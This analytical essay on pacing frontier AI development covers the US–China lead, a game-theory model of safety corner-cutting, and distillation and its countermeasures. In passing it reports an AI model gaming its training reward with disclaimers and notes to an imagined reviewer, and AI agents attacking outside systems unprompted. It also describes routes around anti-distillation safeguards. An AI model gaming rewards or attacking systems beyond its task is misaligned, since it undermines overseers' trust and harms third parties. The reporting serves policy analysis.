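Yet apart from the three discarded days, every pause in the table came after Anthropic weakened its policy. The November delay doesn't depend on what competitors do, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. So a company's written promise is a poor guide to how much time it will spend on safety. A company can drop its promise and still pause when it sees a serious enough problem, but nothing then obliges it to pause for long enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expresses doubt that market pressure will allow that.

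Amodei thinks competition can also strengthen safety, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, OpenAI made the same promise.

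The same blogger agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that this can work, but thinks neither company has given the evaluators everything it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which makes its competitors hurry too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He has concluded that voluntary commitments aren't enough and wants laws that bind every frontier developer.

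### When safety work makes a better product

Some safety work makes models more useful. The best-documented case is the human-feedback training behind InstructGPT. In results OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI also found that the training made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect often called an "alignment tax", though mixing in some of the original pre-training recovered most of the loss.

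Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of its reinforcement-learning environments. Some contained tasks that didn't work properly, and others let the model earn rewards without doing the task. Training in such environments wastes compute and teaches the model to cheat. In February, Mythos Preview had started addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and loading its answers with disclaimers because this earned rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits. Most companies would call such fixes quality control, and a programmer who wants working software has as much reason to want them as a safety researcher does.

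Reliability also helps sell models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful help with hacking, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, and was also much better at hacking. This doesn't show that the safety training had no drawbacks, because Astra improved in many other ways too. OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

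Neither company's account of its 2026 pauses shows how much capability a current frontier model loses through safety training. The InstructGPT result is real but old, and the loss may be different for models that work as agents for hours at a time.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

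### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to explain why competitors might all take less care than any of them would like. Their mathematical model has five main parts:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
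- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

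The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The teams then settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own choice. Their level of safety is

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution. The formula gives *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The teams stop there because a further cut in safety gains them nothing. If one team cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Each extra win is worth 0.5, because half of them end safely and a rival's success is worth nothing, so the team gains about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more dangerous, so it also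 loses 0.005, which cancels the gain. At a safety level of 0.8, the same cut would bring a gain of 0.008 and still a loss of only 0.005, so each team would keep cutting.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

All four rows use *µ* = 1. More teams make a disaster more likely, because each team has less chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. The risk falls when there is less enmity between teams, because losing to a careful rival is less bad.

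In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can make the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead takes only 0.3 of the possible precautions, because if it took more, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, this information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's February policy similarly makes pausing depend on having a significant lead.

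Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams reason alike, but their rule for who wins can also be used to estimate how much one team would gain from looser ethics. The result depends on *µ*, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting. If one of two teams keeps its safety at 0.5 and the other takes no precautions, the reckless team wins 87.5% of the time when *µ* = 1, and about 60% of the time when *µ* = 5. Every win by the reckless team is a disaster. The pauses of 2026 took weeks, while the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, which suggests that *µ* is fairly large. But even a large *µ* wouldn't guarantee safety, because with the 11 leading American and Chinese companies as teams and full enmity between them, the formula gives complete safety only if *µ* is at least 11.

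The model leaves out several things that matter for the race between American and Chinese companies. It treats every precaution as a loss of speed, although fixing faulty training environments can improve an AI model. It assumes every team feels the same enmity towards every other team, but OpenAI may fear DeepSeek more than it fears Anthropic, or the reverse. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in 2026 several companies' AI models broke into other organisations' systems before any company had won the race.

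The model also leaves out copying, so a team that slows down has no effect on its rivals' capabilities. In practice, Chinese companies learn from American models and sometimes distil them, so an American pause would eventually leave them with less to copy. That gives the leader less reason to fear being overtaken and to cut its precautions as a result. But copying also keeps followers close, which would reduce the leader's precautions if they depend on the size of its lead.

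## Whether an American slowdown would give China the lead

The pauses of 2026 delayed American companies by weeks, but some of their leaders now want a much longer slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. Amodei's first reason is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, which he says has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

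He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Qian quotes him as saying that slowing down within democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If US companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

Some of Chinese developers' progress comes from American models, so an American slowdown could slow them too. A seven-month American lead would be used up by seven months of lost time only if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed whatever American companies did.

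### How distillation works

Distillation transfers skills from one model to another. In outline, a developer goes through five steps:

1. It writes a large number of prompts that call for the skills its own model lacks, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, along with any reasoning or actions that the stronger model shows.
3. It throws out the bad answers. With software, it can run the code and keep only what works.
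4. It trains its own model to reproduce the saved answers, fragment by fragment, just as pre-training teaches a model to reproduce text from the internet.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, so that the model also learns from its own attempts.

Copying a stronger model saves resources because the developer gets that model's successful attempts without having to work through the failures. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so its own model has to attempt hard problems repeatedly until something works. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

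The technique is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same, according to CNAS (2026). The dispute is about companies that copy a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation also has limits. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. None of the four matched R1 on any of the three tests. On one of them, a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the largest of the four scored 72.6% and the smallest scored 28.9%.

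### The alleged copying and the countermeasures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. OpenAI and Google published similar evidence. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges with Claude and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself.

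In September Anthropic made a much larger accusation, attributing to Alibaba 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. It said five Chinese companies had together collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and only it can see the accounts. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because the internet is now full of text by both, and a model could learn to do this from ordinary pre-training.

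In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy. They now hide the models' full reasoning and run programs that look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though they might also reduce its revenue by 5% to 7%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

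Even a 99% cut in the data might leave enough to be useful. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, it collected more than a trillion tokens, and the remaining 1% would be about 12 billion. Epoch AI says around four billion are enough to distil R1. However, the data that gets through is probably less valuable because it no longer includes the full reasoning.

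There are other ways around the countermeasures. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude through computers outside China, and some of which also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Anthropic can't easily hide what Claude does when it writes software, because many of its actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's computer. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't remove the incentive to copy.

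### Turning compute into months

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far ahead American companies would be if they could stop all copying, and ChinaTalk, which published an analysis of a possible slowdown in December 2026, considers this the best estimate so far. According to ChinaTalk, the institute starts from leading American laboratories' roughly 16-fold advantage in compute over Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The institute then estimates, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months.

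Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so 16 times the compute is four doublings. Thirteen months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. For any ratio of American to Chinese compute, *R*, the lead in months is

lead = 3.25 × log₂(*R*)

The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are therefore worth two doublings, as if each Chinese laboratory had four times as many chips. Using a different method, Epoch AI reached a similar figure, concluding that distillation can probably save a developer several times its compute. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that testers measure.

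On this model, halving American compute would cost the United States 3.25 months. How much of the lead would survive depends on whether distillation always recovers 6.5 months or always recovers half of the lead:

| American compute kept | Ratio to China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
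| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 | 3.25 months | None | 1.6 months |

"None" means that China would draw level. It would not be ahead, because distillation can't take a model far past the one it copies.

### Doubts about the estimate

The conversion assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing quickly. If four doublings are worth 13 months, the combined effect of more compute and better methods must grow about 13-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months. That is about a threefold gain a year, so compute would have to grow more than fourfold a year to supply the rest.

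Chinese laboratories may not be able to keep increasing their compute now that Washington has restricted their access to rented chips. If their compute stopped growing, closing a 16-fold gap through better methods alone would take them about 30 months instead of 13. The 13-month estimate may therefore understate how much time America has.

The ratio of 16 may be too high. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one for the whole country, and at about 3.5 to one for a leading American laboratory over its Chinese counterpart. By the same formula, a ninefold advantage gives a lead of 10.3 months and a 3.5-fold advantage gives 5.9 months. The second figure is close to the measured lag, so almost none of the lag would be left to attribute to distillation. The right ratio depends partly on which companies are compared. The 3.5-to-one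 figure can't apply to MiniMax or Zhipu, whose combined spending on compute was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, but it might fit one of China's technology giants.

The evidence on distillation is also thin. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, which a company copying Claude can't do. The savings varied widely between tests. On one set of mathematics problems, the copies needed roughly hundreds of times less pre-training compute than other models with similar scores, but on a set of science questions, only several times less.

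Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, thinks that as much data as MiniMax may have collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But he doubts that distillation alone is enough, because a model that reasons well in many settings usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude would still have the equipment and experience it had built up for such training.

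Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which matches the Institute for Progress's figures. Khan also co-wrote the institute's report on pacing, so the two estimates may not be independent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written a year earlier, equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, while the institute's conversion gives just under 11 months.

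ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months by following. It calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist close behind the leader meets less wind. Besides copying answers, a follower can buy training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price, steal secrets, or hear about a promising technique from researchers who talk too freely.

Epoch AI is more sceptical that ideas spread quickly enough to make up for a shortage of chips. A small team of academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Ideas also spread from China to America, because American companies read Chinese papers.

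### Limiting compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits what goes into developing models, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

How much of its lead America would lose depends heavily on the form of the limit. If every American laboratory gave up half its compute and then grew as before, America would lose about three months, once. If the government instead froze compute at its present level, America would lose another 3.25 months each time China doubled its own. A freeze that looked harmless in its first year could therefore end America's lead in its fourth.

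Parrack proposes capping only the compute that companies use for research and development, while letting them sell AI as widely as they can. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as its competitor does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns. By his reasoning, an American laboratory with equally good models could keep up with its Chinese counterpart using less than 30% of its own compute, and could use the rest for safety, security and customers. If China put half its compute into research and American developers matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else.

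Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not slow progress at all, because it would prevent failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled releases like OpenAI's. That is possible but optimistic, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed it by seven weeks at most, and avoiding them wouldn't make up for a year-long slowdown.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They would first define which kinds of automated research are dangerous. The government would encourage a company to move staff and chips into safety work, or into spreading existing AI more widely, only if the company crossed a threshold. The researchers say models might improve much faster than today even if automated research were slowed. In their summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*,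 they say they aren't certain whether the benefits of slowing this research outweigh the drawbacks.

Slowing research changes the speed at which America moves, not just its starting point. Suppose that American laboratories worked at a fraction of their normal pace and Chinese ones carried on at full speed. The time before China overtook them would be the American head start divided by the share of speed that America gave up:

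| American pace | With a 6.5-month head start | With a 13-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 26 months | 52 months |

The shorter head start applies if Chinese developers could keep their present speed without new American models to copy, and the longer one if they had to get past the last American model by themselves. If American development stopped completely, for example, they might match the best American model after 6.5 months by copying it. With no newer model to copy, they wouldn't surpass it using their own compute until about the thirteenth month, based on the Institute for Progress's figures.

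Amodei is right that America's lead limits how long its developers can slow down without falling behind, but that limit may be twice the measured lead. He thinks even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 13-month head start would just cover one year, but two years would require Chinese developers to slow down too.

The best argument against limiting automated research is that America would give up the one advantage that might widen its lead. If AI made Chinese research 50% faster while American companies held back, China would gain six months every year and erase a 13-month American lead in just over two years. The loss would start slowly, because Chinese laboratories would first need models good enough to do the research, as well as chips for the experiments. But if Washington noticed the loss late, lifting the limit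 might not be enough for America to catch up.

### Releasing models later

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies build models as fast as before but test them for longer before releasing them to the public. This isn't pacing in the strict sense, because capabilities inside the laboratories don't grow any more slowly. ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is heading in this direction anyway.

Suppose that American companies waited an extra six months to release new models. If Chinese developers' progress depended on copying the newest public model, their lag behind the best model inside an American laboratory would grow from 6.5 months to 12.5, while the gap between publicly available models would stay at 6.5 months. If their progress didn't depend on copying at all, they would stay 6.5 months behind the best internal model, and the public gap would shrink to two weeks.

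Either way, America would still build the more capable system first, so ChinaTalk concludes that later releases would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. The public could easily think the gap was closing, because newspapers would report that Chinese models had nearly caught up. Politicians might then demand an end to delays that were working.

Very long delays would bring fewer benefits. Once Chinese developers were 13 months behind, they would be relying on their own compute, so a longer delay couldn't set them back further. It would only let their public models catch up with older American ones.

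Delays would cost American companies sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of that revenue would go to Chinese competitors. A customer who can't buy the newest Claude can still buy the previous one, which would remain better than most alternatives unless the delay was very long. The bigger worry is that companies need revenue to buy chips, and the whole argument depends on their advantage in chips.

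Delaying American releases could also improve security. Fist and colleagues calculate that Chinese and open-weight models reach a given capability about eight months after the leading American models, so restricting a dangerous American model reduces the risk only temporarily. If the delay also slowed Chinese developers, banks and hospitals would have longer to repair their software before anyone could download a model able to attack it.

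### How the lead could leak away

Both scenarios depend on American companies keeping control of what they build. A thief who took a model's weights wouldn't need to distil it, and a slowdown would make the theft more valuable because the stolen model would go out of date more slowly. Parrack accepts that the leading laboratories aren't on course to be secure against a foreign government's spies. He treats this as a reason to slow down, since companies could use the time to improve their security. That works only if they improve it early, because a company that spent the first year of a slowdown on other things would leave a frontier model exposed to theft for that year.

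Chinese companies can also get around export controls. If they found new ways to rent or smuggle American chips during a slowdown, the ratio in the formula would fall, and each halving would take another 3.25 months off the lead. A government that planned to slow its own laboratories would have to enforce its controls more strictly than one that planned to keep racing.

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. If five American companies shared a ninefold national advantage equally, each would have less than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. Under the formula, that would give each company a lead of less than three months. Beijing has shown no sign of pooling its chips, and American companies could pool theirs in response, but Amodei says some forms of cooperation between them are legally difficult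 and would need the government's support.

### How much of a lead is enough?

Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead, through stricter export controls and measures against distillation, and that it would then feel more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

Qian suspects that no lead will ever feel large enough. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. In her account, if Chinese models are behind, people point to China's electricity, data or returning researchers. If those don't matter much at the frontier, they point to its factories and open-weight models, and say that America can't risk its only advantage. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating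 the speed of AI development.

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The same could be said of a lead of 12 or 24 months. Amodei advises keeping the lead "as large as possible", without specifying how large it must be before the United States could use some of it to slow down.

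People who want to wait can reasonably reply that nobody knows exactly how far behind China is, and that if the first country to build AGI gained a permanent advantage, even a small chance of coming second would be a serious danger. But this reply would justify waiting indefinitely too, because a longer lead always makes coming second a little less likely. It also overlooks the other danger, since a country that never slows down for fear of losing the race accepts whatever risk there is of losing control of its own AI.

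One solution would be to state in advance how large a lead would be enough to consider slowing down. Anthropic has said that its preferred policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and by the Institute for Progress's figures, ending distillation would be enough to reach 12. If American companies reached the stated lead and Washington still refused to consider slowing down, Qian's diagnosis would look correct.

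Her point about factories and products also suggests that the effect of a slowdown depends on what it covers. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will do best at applying AI, for example in robots and drones, and describes a scenario in which China accepts being a year or two behind in models but uses them much more widely. A slowdown that covered only frontier research would leave American companies free to compete in applications, but a general ban on new data centres, which some members of Congress have proposed, would restrict them there too.

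### What Washington and Beijing have said

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September proposal, but Donald Trump rejected it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Sam Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agrees with Trump.

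Beijing objected to the proposal for nearly the opposite reason. The state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of the global governance of AI. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while slowing American laboratories. Chinese officials have little reason to think that the plan offers China anything.

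The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a slowdown. CBS News reported in September that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a safety channel, and in November Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither agreement limits how quickly anyone develops frontier models. Before the September summit, CNAS predicted that it would disappoint the laboratory leaders calling for a coordinated slowdown, and argued that any agreement would need verification instead of trust.

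Verification is the hardest practical problem. With a gap of only six or seven months between the two countries, a secret six-month training run could change who was ahead. Fist and colleagues want the two governments to use their talks to draft joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking each other. An inspector might be able to tell from a data centre's power use and temperature whether it was training a new model or only running an old one, as long as the operator wasn't trying to hide it. But a rule that allowed reinforcement learning only to make models safer might be impossible to verify, even in principle.

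Each side would also have to be confident that the other had no undeclared data centres. Fist and colleagues would have intelligence agencies look for them, which could use satellite images and records of chip sales. But most of the promising technical methods don't yet have working prototypes, so a verified agreement is unlikely soon. This makes ChinaTalk's conclusion more important, because it implies that the United States could slow down somewhat without waiting for an agreement.

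### What China would need to overtake

If American companies slow down or cut off access to their models, they may push Chinese laboratories to rely less on copying. Some people in Chinese AI would welcome that. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling any models except ByteDance's own, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites another reason, as paraphrased by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which is that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap with the Americans and would make it difficult to surpass them.

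AI Under Heaven compares this with the Soviet Union, where officials ordered engineers to copy an American microchip exactly, which kept the industry behind. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, whose methods American developers have adopted. But one person familiar with DeepSeek told the newsletter that without ChatGPT, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't learn to originate as well as imitate.

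Epoch AI lists three ways a laboratory can make up for having few chips: inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Only the first could put it ahead, but the other two can help it get close enough for one invention to do so.

That invention would have to be a very large advance. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need a method 16 times as efficient to match the leader without copying it. At the usual rate of improvement, that is about two and a half years of progress in a single step. The laboratory would also have to keep the method secret from American competitors with more chips, so most Chinese developers would have to give up the openness that has made them popular around the world.

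A smaller invention could be enough if American companies had already slowed down. If American compute were cut by three-quarters, for example, the ratio would be four to one, and a fourfold improvement would close the gap. An American government that chose to slow down would therefore need to be ready to speed up again and to watch for signs of an original Chinese method, such as a model that beats every American one on hard, unpublished tests.
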